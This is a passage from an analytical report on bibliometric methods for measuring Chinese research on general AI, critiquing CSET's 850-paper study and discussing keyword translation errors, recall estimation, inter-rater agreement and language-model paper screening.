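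Aiken and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to find papers on developing language models. They used one prompt to summarise each paper's title and abstract in a sentence and another to classify the summary. They reported 88 percent precision and 100 percent recall. The random sample they tested this on probably contained few papers on such a rare subject, so the recall figure is weak evidence that the method finds nearly all relevant papers. Still, an analyst could write the criteria from her list of precursors into a similar prompt and check the answers against a few hundred papers she has labelled herself. She would have to check Chinese-language papers separately, because Aiken and colleagues classified only English-language ones.

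Citation clusters are most useful when researchers avoid the expected vocabulary. A laboratory that describes self-improving AI as "agentic capability" still has to cite the work it builds on, so its papers may fall in the same cluster as papers that use plainer terms. CSET's *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI* describes how the clusters are built from direct citation links. The method can also group papers written in different languages, provided the database includes them.

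Clusters have drawbacks too. New papers have few citations, so recent work is hard to place in a cluster. Some clusters combined papers on very different subjects. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* reports that the tool now groups papers by similarity of text as well as by citations. Each time the clusters are rebuilt, earlier analyses also become harder to repeat. A note on CSET's *Defining Computer Vision, Natural Language Processing, and Robotics Research Clusters* explains that the old cluster numbers no longer matched the map after a 2021 update, so an analyst should save the list of papers in a cluster as well as its number.

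The methods disagree so much that using more than one is worthwhile. In the test on 72 million publications, five million papers counted as AI research under at least one of the four methods, but only about 595,000 did under all four.

### Errors in a published keyword list

In 2022 Hannas and colleagues published a list of more than 100 English keywords for advanced AI, most with Chinese equivalents. They called it "a first attempt" and said they were still working out how broad it should be. Searching for several of the entries would return the wrong papers.

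| English entry | Chinese in the list | What a search would retrieve | Better term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search | 建筑搜索, "building search" | Papers about buildings, if anything | 架构搜索 |
| Embodiment | 体现, "to reflect" or "to express" | Papers from every field | 具身 |
| Intelligence explosion | 知识爆炸, "knowledge explosion" | Papers on how schools and libraries cope with the growth of knowledge | 智能爆炸 |
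| Relative strength index (RSI) | 相对强度指数 | Papers on share prices | None needed |
| Parameter | 参数 | Much of science and engineering | None needed |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 囚徒困境 | Papers on economics and game theory | None needed |

"Architecture search" in AI means using a program to look for better neural network designs. The Shanghai Innovation Institute's system that produced 106 network designs is an example, so this entry should find the research most relevant to self-improving AI. But the entry translates "architecture" as 建筑, which refers to the architecture of buildings. The same list correctly uses 架构 in 认知架构, its entry for "cognitive architecture", so a reader can spot the mistake by comparing the two entries.

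The technical term for AI with a body is 具身智能. It doesn't contain 体现, which means "embody" in the sense that a policy embodies a principle. 体现 is an everyday verb that could appear in an abstract on any subject, so searching for it would return a great many irrelevant papers and miss many relevant ones.

The stock-market index is probably in the list because somebody misread the abbreviation RSI, which in discussions of AGI stands for recursive self-improvement. That term has its own entry, 递归自我完善, but the translation is also questionable. 自我完善, which the list gives separately for "self-improving", usually refers to a person improving their character, and it appears in a Communist Party slogan about the Party reforming itself. Searching for it alone would retrieve a large literature on Party discipline. 自我改进 is closer to the technical sense.

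"Parameter" and "prisoner's dilemma" are poor keywords in any language, even though they translate accurately. Nearly every quantitative paper has parameters. The prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about whether two people will cooperate, comes up in some discussions of AI but far more often in economics. Either term might be useful when combined with a term such as "general AI".

A mistranslated search term is harder to notice than one that is too broad, which wastes the analyst's time but returns obviously irrelevant papers, such as ones on share prices. If she searches for 建筑搜索, which uses the word for the architecture of buildings, and finds nothing, she may wrongly conclude that Chinese scientists aren't working on architecture search.

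These errors don't show that the 2023 study was wrong. CSET said it tested the study's translations for authenticity, and its readers would have thrown out irrelevant papers. CSET also used several other kinds of search that could have recovered papers the keywords missed.

A safer way to build a bilingual list is to take the terms from papers instead of translating them. Many Chinese journals print an English abstract and keywords beside the Chinese ones, so an analyst can see how authors translate their own terms. For its general list of AI keywords, CSET started with a few obvious terms in each language, collected words that appeared alongside them, and kept those that tended to occur in relevant papers. It developed the English and Chinese lists independently, which avoids forcing one language's vocabulary onto the other. However, the lists don't match, so a topic may be easier to find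 in one language than in the other.

### Using good papers to find more

In the second round of CSET's search method, an analyst can search by authors' names, grant numbers and funding codes that cover a whole field. CNKI's subject codes and "related papers" suggestions can also turn up work that uses unexpected vocabulary.

In CSET's 2023 study, a second round of searching more than doubled the number of papers. The early searches found about 500, some of which CSET removed as off topic. It then picked out roughly the best third and searched for other papers by their authors, which added about 130 for a total of 506. This implies that about 376 of the original papers had remained. CSET then searched by leading scientists, funding codes, subject codes, related papers and institute websites, and looked through conference proceedings and particular journals. It finished with 850 papers, in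 line with its estimate that a second round can double the count.

CSET had too few people to search for every author, so it used a points system to choose which papers to follow up. A paper needed three points. An expert's approval earned it two, and a highly ranked journal, a national funder, frequent citations and frequent downloads earned it one each. A paper could qualify without the expert's approval, but work by obscure authors in minor journals was less likely to lead the analysts to more papers. CSET could also have found more papers by going through all the bibliographies, but it lacked the resources.

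Searching by name also distorts any later ranking of authors by number of papers. If an analyst searches for everything by a famous scientist and then finds that he is among the most prolific authors in her corpus, his rank is partly a result of her search. She can guard against this by recording how she found each paper, then ranking the authors again using only papers from subject searches.

### Matching names to people and institutions

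When an analyst merges the results into one corpus, the same person may appear under several names. Matching those names to one person, the entity resolution in CSET's fifth step, is unusually hard for Chinese authors who publish in English.

Chinese authors are hard to identify by name in English journals because pinyin, the official system for writing Chinese in the Latin alphabet, gives many characters the same spelling. Mandarin has about 1,280 distinct syllables counting tones, but journals usually leave the tones out, which leaves about a third as many spellings. Some 7,000 characters are in common use, so each spelling covers about 16 of them on average. Surnames don't help much, because they come from a pool of only about 200. The characters 朱松纯 identify the director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence unambiguously, but an English journal may print his name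 as "Zhu Songchun", "Zhu, S.C." or just "Zhu, S."

CSET could not find the Chinese characters for 30 percent of the first authors' romanized names in English-language journals and conferences. Hannas, one of the people doing the matching, had written a book on Chinese characters and the alphabet, so a less experienced team should expect to do worse. Treating two people as one creates an author who seems unusually productive and may appear to connect unrelated laboratories. The opposite mistake makes a prolific scientist look like several minor ones and exaggerates how many people work on the subject. When the evidence from employers, co-authors and personal websites is inconclusive, it is better to leave a name unmatched and say so.

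Different names for the same institution also need to be merged. The 2023 corpus contained 2,943 author affiliations, which CSET reduced to 370 Chinese and 62 foreign institutions. Some institutions had changed their names during the five years. Journals can also appear twice. While cleaning up its records, OpenAlex found that it had listed the Journal of Zhenjiang Medical College separately under its Chinese and English names.

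The same work may exist as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article, which creates duplicates. Aiken and colleagues compare features such as the title, abstract, citations and DOI (a publisher's permanent identifier). They generally merge two records that share one of these features and at least one other detail, such as the year or the authors' surnames. A Chinese article and its English version could easily go unmerged, since their titles and abstracts differ.

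### Estimating how many papers are missing

Recall is easy to calculate in an invented database, where the number of relevant papers is known. In a real search that number is unknown, but an analyst can estimate recall by running two searches and seeing how much they overlap. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some, releasing them and checking how many fish in the next catch are marked.

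Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a keyword search finds 500 relevant papers and a citation search finds 300, with 120 papers in both. The citation search has found 120 of the 500 keyword papers, or 24 percent. If it is equally good at finding all the other relevant papers, then its 300 papers are 24 percent of the total:

estimated total = (500 × 300) ÷ 120 = 1,250

Together the searches found 680 different papers (500 plus 300, minus the 120 duplicates). The estimate implies that about 570 are still missing.

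The calculation assumes that appearing in one search makes a paper no more likely to appear in the other, which is rarely true. A paper by a well-known scientist, with a clear English abstract and many citations, is easy to find by any method, while an obscure paper in a provincial journal may not turn up in any search. The searches then overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate is too low. If there were 2,000 relevant papers, unrelated searches of the same size would share only 75 (500 × 300 ÷ 2,000). With an overlap of 120, the estimate would be 1,250, which is 750 too low.

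Using very different methods reduces this problem, but the methods can be too different. A search of Chinese journals and a search of American conferences would share few papers because they cover different publications, and the small overlap would make the estimate too high. Failing to recognise the same paper under two titles also makes the estimate too high, so entity resolution has to come before the calculation. No calculation of this kind can count papers that neither search could have reached, such as theses in a database the analyst cannot access.

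## Separating research on general capability from routine applications

Most papers that a wide search returns are routine, so an analyst has to discard many of them. In 2023 CSET kept 850 papers and rejected thousands. It did not intend the 850 to represent Chinese AI research in general and gave no exact count of the rejected papers, so the study does not show what share of the country's AI research the 850 make up.

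### What CSET left out, and why

Most of the papers CSET rejected, such as those on self-driving cars, drones, urban surveillance and teaching, used technology that it thought wasn't advanced enough. That is a sound reason to reject a paper on detecting lane markings in the rain, but a paper's subject is a poor guide to its method, and an analyst who rejects papers by subject will miss some that are relevant to general capability. For example, a self-driving car has to predict what other drivers and pedestrians will do, and a researcher working on that problem might find a way of making predictions that is useful in other fields. Similarly, a program that works out what a pupil has misunderstood needs something close to theory of mind, which CSET did count as a precursor.

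CSET also left out an unusually large number of papers on recognising faces, gaits and emotions, on predicting bad behaviour, and on military uses of AI, because it judged that the technology was old and the motivation "more political than exploratory". The age of the technology is a good reason to exclude a paper, but political motivation is a weaker one, because a method can be general whatever its sponsor wanted it for. Politically motivated research is also evidence of what a state wants. If a government paid for ten papers on face recognition for every one on machine reasoning, the ratio would be a clue to its priorities.

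This boundary was also hard to apply consistently. CSET's category of affective computing includes reading feelings from faces and body language, yet emotion recognition is on its list of rejected subjects. Of two papers on the same subject, one could be included and the other rejected, depending on how advanced a reader thought the method was. CSET kept samples of the surveillance and military papers whose technology was advanced or had more general uses. CSET says these samples partly explain the large number of papers on pattern recognition, so the size of that category depends in part on how many it chose to keep.

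CSET rejected pure neuroscience papers, along with papers that used AI only to analyse brain data, because AI played a minor part in them. Three of the 20 organisations that CSET had named in 2022 as having a focus on AGI are missing from the 2023 corpus. CSET attributes two of these absences to the neuroscience rule: the State Key Laboratory of Brain and Cognitive Science, and the Shanghai Center for Brain Science and Brain-Inspired Intelligence. The laboratory is nonetheless connected to AI research through a member who co-wrote the review *Brain-inspired artificial intelligence research* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2024) with Huang Tiejun, a Peking University scientist whom CSET describes as a strong advocate of artificial superintelligence.

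The last big exclusion was brain-computer interfaces. CSET moved most of its 4,078 papers on them to a separate study because few were specifically about AGI. It acknowledged that this left out one of China's possible routes to AGI. By 2025, according to The Washington Times, the Georgetown team had told senior American officials that China was using these interfaces to augment human thinking by linking brains directly to computers.

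The separate study, *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2024), ended with 663 papers. An analyst can't simply add these to the 850, because the team selected them for whether the work could enhance a healthy person's abilities rather than restore lost ones. The team also avoided military applications, on the grounds that other specialists were already studying them. Published military work therefore got little attention in either study.

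The 2024 study was more cautious about exclusions in one respect. The team kept some medical papers because brain implants for healthy people would develop from treatments for patients, and excluding papers on those treatments would make future progress harder to foresee. The same argument could apply to papers on cars and drones, if general methods for robots develop from work on particular machines.

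### Four questions to ask of a paper

An analyst can avoid some of these problems by asking about the research instead of the subject:

1. Is the method new? Applying a known method to fresh data is routine, however good the results.
2. Did the researchers test it on different kinds of task? Ten collections of street photographs are still one kind of task.
3. Does the work address a known obstacle to generality, meaning one that was on the analyst's list before the search began?
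4. Would the methods or results change if the authors deleted every mention of AGI? If not, the term may be only a fashionable label in the introduction, and it shouldn't count in the paper's favour.

A simple rule would be to keep a paper if it addresses a known obstacle and either uses a new method or succeeds on several kinds of task.

| Question | Yamoah and colleagues: fine-tuning for a literature review | *ASI-Evolve*: automated AI research | Pu Muming and others: the China Brain Project |
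|---|---|---|---|
| New method? | No, a known method | Yes, it extends automated design to more of AI development | No, it is a plan |
| Several kinds of task? | No, one | Yes: network design, training data and training algorithms | No tests |
| Known obstacle? | No | Yes, the need for human researchers to improve AI | Yes, in its aims |
| Does the work depend on the goal of general AI? | No | No, the experiments would be the same without the grand name | Yes, general AI is an explicit aim |
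| Decision | Leave out | Keep | File separately |

*Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, an American paper, is an example of a routine application. Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) took a small existing language model and trained it further to choose studies for a single literature review. Its score on a standard measure of accuracy rose by 81 percent over the original model's. That is a large improvement at one task, but the paper gives no evidence that the model got better at anything else.

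*ASI-Evolve* passes despite its modest gains, because the same approach worked on three different parts of AI development.

The borderline paper is a 2016 article in *Neuron* by Pu Muming, Xu Bo and four other scientists. As Hannas and colleagues summarised it in 2020, the article sets out a plan for studying the brain and calls "making a general AI" a grand challenge. It fails the rule because it contains no new method and no test. But the authors were leading figures in the field, and their published statement of purpose is useful evidence of what they wanted to do. An analyst should file such papers separately, so that they can support a claim about aims without inflating the count of technical work. CSET did something similar by putting its 61 papers on AGI as a goal in their own category.

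### What CSET's points system did

CSET used its points system only to choose which authors to look up for more work, so papers that scored too low stayed in the corpus. The full rule was:

- 2 points if the study's expert judged the paper significant
- 1 point if the journal was in the top half of CNKI's rankings, averaged over two measures
- 1 point if the funder was the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the National Social Science Fund or a national ministry
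- 1 point if the paper was in the top half for citations, adjusted for its year of publication
- 1 point if it was in the top half for downloads from CNKI, also adjusted for year

A paper needed 3 of the 6 available points to pass. The expert could neither pass a paper alone nor block one, and none of the other four criteria related to generality. A paper on labelling photographs faster could leave the expert unimpressed and still pass with 3 points, for appearing in a good journal, having a national grant and attracting many citations. A paper on a new approach to machine reasoning that the expert admired would fail with 2 points if it was unfunded, appeared in a minor journal and attracted few citations.

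The point for funding may also have done little to distinguish papers, since most researchers in the team's small 2020 survey had money from the Natural Science Foundation. If every paper earned that point, a paper would need only two of the other three to pass without the expert's support. Half of all papers would do so if each of those three points were decided by a separate coin toss. Only about a third passed, with or without the expert's support, so points were probably harder to get than these assumptions imply.

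### How often two experts agree

The choice of papers for the corpus itself rested on expert opinion, and CSET published no figure for how often a second expert would have made the same choice. The usual way to measure this is to have two people judge the same papers separately and calculate Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

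In an invented example, two reviewers judge 200 papers. They include the same 40 and exclude the same 130. They disagree about the other 30, with each including 15 that the other excludes. Observed agreement is 170 out of 200, or 85 percent.

Each reviewer has included 55 papers, or 27.5 percent. If they had picked papers at random at that rate, both would include a given paper 7.6 percent of the time (0.275 × 0.275) and both would exclude it 52.6 percent of the time (0.725 × 0.725). Chance agreement is therefore about 60 percent, and kappa is:

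(0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.62

The reviewers achieved about 62 percent of the possible agreement beyond chance (a kappa of about 0.62). This is "substantial" by a common rule of thumb, but the corpus could still range from 40 papers, if the analyst keeps only those both reviewers chose, to 70, if she keeps every paper either of them chose. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the reviewers are right, since two people with the same training may make the same mistakes.

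The 2024 study of brain-computer interfaces used two experts working independently. In one round they judged 473 papers that the team had found through researchers whose papers had already been accepted. Both experts rejected 103 papers and both rated 214 as on topic, while only one expert accepted another 109. At least one expert rated the remaining 47 as highly relevant, but the study doesn't report how many of these both experts rated that way. The experts therefore agreed on between 67 and 77 percent of the papers, a kappa of roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

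That is a fairly low score for specialists using an agreed definition. The papers were probably harder to judge than average, because the team found them through relevant work and few would have been obviously off topic. The experts' standards also shifted as they read. When they rechecked all 709 papers collected, they removed 46 that had passed earlier reviews.

Still, the team recorded where the experts disagreed. It kept papers that only one expert had accepted but did not use them to search for more. This is a sensible compromise, because a doubtful paper does less harm as a single entry than as the starting point for a new search.

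### Why a good classifier still returns mostly irrelevant papers

Two experts can't read every paper, so an analyst may want a program to screen them first. Even an accurate program will produce many false hits if relevant papers are rare. Its accuracy consists of **sensitivity** (also called recall) and **specificity**, the share of irrelevant papers it correctly rejects.

In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 papers, 300 (3 percent) are relevant. A classifier has 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity.

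| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 270 | 485 | 755 |
| Rejected | 30 | 9,215 | 9,245 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Only 270 of the 755 papers the classifier keeps are relevant, a precision of 36 percent. It wrongly keeps just 5 percent of the irrelevant papers, but there are so many of them that these mistakes outnumber the relevant papers it keeps. If 21 percent of the collection were relevant, the same classifier would reach a precision of 83 percent. An analyst who reads that a classifier achieved high precision on another collection should therefore check what share of that collection was relevant.

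For someone who plans to read the results, 36 percent is still very useful. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, report that a person spends about 89 seconds on each title and abstract. At that speed, screening all 10,000 papers would take 247 hours, compared with 19 hours for the 755.

A count, by contrast, includes every false hit. The same classifier would flag 500 of 10,000 papers from a country that does no relevant research. The country with 300 relevant papers gets a count of 755, so the country with none would appear to be doing about two-thirds as much work on AGI. A country that doubled its output of routine papers would also seem to be increasing its research on AGI.

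When relevant papers are rare, specificity affects precision more than sensitivity does. The medical screening tests in *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews* give realistic figures, although the models are now old. GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 85 percent and a specificity of 97 percent, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had 94 and 85 percent. On the invented collection, GPT-4o would find 255 relevant papers and 291 false hits. Gemini would find 27 more relevant papers, but also 1,164 more false hits.

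Often the best remedy is to start with a better collection of papers. In the brain-computer study, a keyword search returned 1,562 papers, and both experts accepted only 106 of them, or 7 percent. Of the 473 papers found through authors the team already trusted, both accepted at least 45 percent. The study's own comparison makes the improvement look bigger because it counts papers rejected by at least one expert in the first round (93 percent) but only those rejected by both in the second (22 percent).

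### How well language models screen papers

Huotala and colleagues tested 15 language models on a sample of 1,726 papers from 24 published reviews in software engineering, comparing the models' choices with the reviewers'. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, the seven older models averaged 0.347 and the eight newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 0.365.

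The small gain is surprising, given how much language models have improved at other things. Huotala and colleagues ran most of the newer models at a low reasoning setting, and stronger models have come out since, so scores above 0.365 may be possible. But the scores varied more between reviews than between models, which suggests that an analyst has more to gain from choosing a question that a model can answer from an abstract, and stating it clearly, than from paying for the latest model.

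Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *SciLitBench*, got better results by combining models. They tested 22 models with openly available weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) on a search that had returned 42,981 records, then had several of the best models vote. The table compares their results with those of other recent studies. The last three rows come from Huotala and colleagues' summary of earlier work.

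| Test | Relevant papers found | Precision or specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Vote by several open models, cautious setting (Zabaleta and Lin) | 100% | Precision 27.5% |
| The same, less cautious | At least 98% | Precision 41% |
| Llama and Mistral models on four medical reviews, average over 515 prompts (*Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*) | 84% | Precision 18.5%, specificity 37% |
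| GPT-5.1 on 1,000 medical abstracts | 32 to 72% | Not given |
| GPT-4o on four software engineering reviews | 50 to 100% | Precision 31 to 76% |
| Models tuned in stages on health technology reviews | 100% | Specificity 86 to 93% |

The perfect recall in the first row may be an overestimate. Zabaleta and Lin measured it on a test set with at most 52 relevant papers. They then applied the same setting to the rest of the collection, where it rejected 36,816 records. They checked 500 of those by hand and found two relevant papers. If that rate holds for all the rejected records, the models missed about 147 relevant papers. The project found 1,819, so recall would be about 93 percent. Two misses are too few for a precise estimate, and the number of missed papers could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to more than 500.

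The kind of error a model makes can also depend on the collection. In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025), several models found most of the relevant papers in a set of 821 abstracts but also accepted many irrelevant ones. On a set of 7,741 abstracts, of which only 71 were relevant, most models missed many of the relevant papers. The models' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy, so an analyst can't safely check only the papers a model marks as uncertain.

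These tests were mostly about medicine and software engineering, where a reviewer can look for something as definite as a clinical trial of a particular drug. Whether a paper addresses an obstacle to general AI is a vaguer question, and none of the tests covered it. Some of the answers may also be missing from the abstract, such as whether researchers tested a method on several kinds of task. When Zabaleta and Lin had models extract information from full papers, the models gave the right publication year 97 percent of the time, but the best recovered only 30 percent of the evaluation results that human readers had recorded. For now, an analyst could use a model to remove obviously irrelevant papers but would need people to answer the four questions.

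### Whether a model would make the selection reproducible

CSET admitted that its experts' selections "cannot be reproduced externally". Screening papers with a language model could solve part of this problem. If an analyst publishes the prompt, the settings and the list of papers, others can run the same screening and compare the results. Zabaleta and Lin recommend open models for this because anyone can save a copy of one, whereas a company can change a model it hosts without users noticing.

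Using a model also forces the analyst to write down her criteria, which improves both the record and the results. In Zabaleta and Lin's tests, specifying what to include and exclude raised the screening score by 29 percent over a generic request. Huotala and colleagues had models answer each criterion separately, then combined the answers with a fixed formula. The decisions were only slightly worse than when the model made an overall judgment. An outsider who disagreed with CSET about a drone paper could then see which criterion the paper had failed and dispute that decision.

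A model can repeat the same mistake every time. The models that Huotala and colleagues compared agreed closely with one another, scoring 0.83 on a measure similar to kappa, but matched the human reviewers only moderately well. Models learn from much of the same data, so they may share errors. This makes a second model a weaker check than a second expert. Experts would still decide what counts, but through written criteria and labelled test papers that others can inspect.

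A selection can be reproducible without being good. In 2020 Hannas and colleagues started with 561 papers on brain-inspired AI, took their 2,191 keywords and, where they could, assigned each by hand to one of ten research problems. They kept the 352 papers with at least one assigned keyword. Anyone with the list of assignments could repeat that exactly, but it only shows which keywords researchers chose for their own papers. The 2023 team read more deeply, but nobody else could repeat its selection.

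Training a model on an expert's past decisions might preserve more of that depth. Yamoah and colleagues drew on a review in which people had rated more than 8,500 titles and abstracts. A team that saved its decisions could do something similar, and others could then use the model to approximate the expert's judgment, including its mistakes. Training would require the rejected papers too. An outsider who has only the 850 papers CSET chose can look for ones that don't belong, but can't easily look for ones CSET wrongly left out.

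The rejected papers are worth keeping even if nobody trains a model on them. An analyst can record a reason for each rejection, such as "known method, one task", and have a second expert judge a few hundred papers, drawn at random from both the accepted and the rejected, without seeing the first decision. Publishing those records would let readers calculate how often the two agreed and estimate how many relevant papers were wrongly rejected as routine.

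## The 850-paper study of China and what its numbers show

In 2023 CSET drew four conclusions from its 850 papers:

1. China is actively researching general AI.
2. The researchers form a broad talent base.
3. The research is most concentrated in the Beijing area.
4. Foreign contributions support the work but are not its main drivers.

CSET's 850-paper study backed each conclusion with counts of topics, authors, institutions or foreign affiliations. Most of the counts are probably accurate, but several support weaker conclusions than CSET drew, mainly because of how it gathered the papers.

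### What the corpus contains

CSET chose the years 2018 to 2022 to capture research published after the State Council's 2017 plan, and also kept a few papers from early 2023. Its first searches found about 500 papers, of which at most about 376 are among the final 850. The later rounds relied heavily on known authors, institutes and journals, so the corpus partly reflects which ones the team already knew.

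CSET assigned 105 papers to more than one of its categories, for a total of 995 topic assignments. In another 61 papers, researchers discussed AGI as a goal without working on a particular problem. To save time, the team recorded only three authors for most papers, and occasionally four. It recorded the first author, the second if the two had shared the work equally, any corresponding author, and the last author, who is often the senior scientist. This produced about 1,760 Chinese names, out of more than 2,000 people on the papers. The authors listed affiliations with 370 Chinese and 62 foreign institutions.

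The table lists the 12 Chinese institutions with the most papers. The last column shows whether each was among the 20 organisations that CSET named in 2022 as focused on AGI.

| Institution | City | Papers | Named in 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peking University | Beijing | 153 | No |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) Institute of Automation | Beijing | 152 | Yes |
| Tsinghua University | Beijing | 139 | No |
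| University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Beijing | 104 | No |
| Zhejiang University | Hangzhou | 61 | No |
| Suzhou University | Suzhou | 45 | No |
| Nanjing University | Nanjing | 41 | No |
| Xi'an Jiaotong University | Xi'an | 40 | No |
| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | Beijing | 39 | Yes |
| Dalian University of Technology | Dalian | 38 | No |
| CAS Institute of Computing Technology | Beijing | 36 | No |
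| Beijing University of Technology | Beijing | 35 | No |

The list includes no companies, although CSET named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and JD.com in 2022. Their absence is unsurprising in a corpus that did not focus on language models.

### The smaller sample from 2020

CSET considers its results consistent with those of the 2020 study, which sorted 352 papers on brain-inspired AI into ten research problems. People had a large part in making the earlier sample, although CSET calls it "machine-generated". Hannas and colleagues narrowed down about 22,000 search results, edited the remaining sets manually, and then assigned the keywords by hand. The sample included only papers from Chinese-language journals in CNKI, published between 2010 and 2019, so it left out papers Chinese scientists published in English.

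Both studies found papers in every category. Their agreement is weak evidence, because three people worked on both studies, the categories are similar, and both samples cover 2018 and 2019. The 2020 team also discarded any paper whose keywords matched none of the ten problems, so every remaining paper was certain to match at least one.

The 209 discarded papers, 37 percent of the original 561, are more informative. They give a rough measure of how much research under the brain-inspired label was about something less ambitious, or at least had vaguer keywords. The 2023 study has no equivalent figure.

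The 561 papers also suggest that a government campaign can raise a publication count. The yearly total rose from 58 in 2015 to 102 in 2016, when China began its push to merge AI with brain science, then fell to 80 in 2017. Some of the increase may have been new research. But some could have come from provincial institutes changing their keywords, which would fit the expert's observation that they took the money and carried on as before. Hannas and colleagues were suitably careful about what the sample showed, writing that Chinese researchers were addressing the hard problems "or at least" appreciated them.

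### Whether China is researching general AI

The main evidence for this conclusion is that CSET found Chinese papers in all 12 of its categories. But CSET wrote search terms for each category and kept the papers that fit, so an empty category would have been surprising. China also publishes so much on AI that a search on almost any AI topic would find some Chinese papers. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, estimates that mainland China's share of global AI publications rose from under 5 percent in 2000 to nearly 36 percent in 2025.

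The share of a country's AI research devoted to precursors of general AI would be better evidence of unusual effort than the number of precursor papers. In a hypothetical example, country A publishes 100,000 AI papers in five years, including 850 on precursors, and country B publishes 30,000, including 450 on precursors. A has nearly twice as many precursor papers, but they make up 0.85 percent of its AI research, compared with 1.5 percent in B. If either country is putting unusual effort into general AI, it is more likely to be B.

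CSET did not apply its procedure to any other country, so it had nothing to compare the 850 papers with. It could have made a rougher comparison, because its Emerging Technology Observatory had data on both China and the United States. OODA Loop, a technology news site, reported Observatory figures showing that China was ahead of the United States as a top producer of research in more than half of AI's "hottest" fields. Those fields are much broader than CSET's precursors, however. Computer vision alone made up about 32 percent of AI research.

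Ynetnews' *China takes the lead in AI research, prompting concerns over global competition* reported that the 850 papers put China at the "spearhead" of AGI research compared with the West, and the United States in particular. But CSET had no comparable figure for the United States, and an equally thorough search might have found more than 850 American papers.

CSET had three other reasons for calling the effort genuine: China's presence in leading publications, the amount of relevant research in credible Chinese journals, and its own view of how exploratory the papers were. The presence in leading publications partly reflects the search method, since the team specifically looked for Chinese papers in the proceedings of NeurIPS and AAAI, two of the most prestigious AI conferences. CSET's view of how exploratory the papers were could have been the best evidence, because it required reading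 the papers and not just counting them. But the report gives only the overall verdict, without the experts' ratings of individual papers.

The team searched NeurIPS and AAAI only for 2021 and 2022, because of what it had available locally, so it probably missed many relevant papers from 2018 to 2020. This skews the corpus toward recent work, and a rise in the number of papers from 2018 to 2022 would therefore not show that the effort was growing.

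The study found several hundred papers, many from the country's best institutions, which is evidence that Chinese scientists were doing research on general AI and not only talking about it. However, these papers may simply be what a very large AI research community produces, and the study does not rule that out.

### How broad the talent base is

CSET recorded 1,760 Chinese authors, of whom 1,515, or 86 percent, appeared on only one paper. Another 245 appeared on two or more, including 32 on five or more. Since the papers typically have three to five authors each, any 850 of them would yield a couple of thousand names unless a small group had written most of them. The total rules out such a group, and the spread across 370 institutions is further evidence against one. Otherwise, the number of authors mainly reflects the size of the corpus.

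Co-writing one paper is also poor evidence that someone is interested in AGI. A student who helps with a paper on learning from few examples and then takes a job at a bank counts as much as a scientist who has worked on the problem for a decade. CSET's short summary of the study describes the authors as a broad group of scholars "working under a mandate" to achieve a first-mover advantage, but an author count can't show that any of them had a mandate or knew of one.

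The number of people with more than one paper, 245, is a better measure of sustained interest, but it has errors in both directions. CSET did not have the resources to look up every author's other work, so a fuller search would have found more papers by some who appear only once. Others may be counted as two people because the team couldn't match many names in English-language journals to Chinese characters.

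Ten scientists top the list, with seven or more papers each. Five of them work at the CAS Institute of Automation, including its director, Xu Bo. A director may be listed last on many of his staff's papers, and CSET deliberately recorded last authors. Another of the ten, Gao Wen of Peking University, has published more than 1,000 papers, mostly on computer vision and video coding. Even 20 papers in the corpus would be less than 2 percent of his output.

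CSET noted that the ten had also come up in its earlier internet research and treated this as further support for China's claims. But one of its later searches looked specifically for papers by leading scientists it had already identified, so finding the ten again was not independent confirmation.

### The 17 institutions that reappeared

CSET made a similar argument about institutions. Of the 20 organisations it had named in 2022, 17 appeared in the corpus, with an average of 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for all Chinese institutions. CSET concluded that the figures "affirm the validity of the earlier selections".

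This test was easy to pass. In 2023 CSET said the 20 organisations were chosen for their public statements, but according to the 2022 study, Hannas and colleagues had also considered each organisation's status, accomplishments and published research. An organisation selected partly because it publishes on advanced AI is likely to appear in a collection of papers on advanced AI. The 2023 team made this even more likely by searching for papers by scientists it already knew and taking featured studies from the websites of AI institutes.

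The gap between averages of 25.2 and 3.9 papers is less striking than it looks. The 17 organisations have about 428 papers in total (17 × 25.2), counting a paper once for each of them listed on it. The Institute of Automation alone has 152 of these, and it publishes two of the journals that CSET searched, one of them the successor to the other. Excluding the Institute of Automation and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, the other 15 average about 16 papers. That is still four times the overall average, but the overall average includes hundreds of institutions with only a paper or two, so a large institute will exceed it on nearly any subject.

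Ten of the 12 institutions with the most papers were not on the 2022 list, although several organisations on it have close ties to Peking University and Tsinghua. CSET acknowledged that its figures also indicated research elsewhere.

Horizon Robotics was on the list but had no papers in the corpus, even though it was the source of one of the clearest declarations of intent in the 2022 study by Hannas and colleagues. The company advertised for researchers with the words "Our mission is to build artificial general intelligence". Hannas and colleagues described its General AI Lab in California's Silicon Valley, where they said no other major Chinese company was explicitly researching general AI. CSET explained the company's absence from the corpus by calling it a smaller operation. Its researchers may also have published from a Californian address or not published at all.

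A fairer test would use only papers found by topic and compare the 20 organisations with others of similar size on the share of their AI papers that were about precursors. If the organisations that had declared an interest in general AI had a clearly higher share, that would suggest their declarations reflect their research.

### Beijing and the 70 percent

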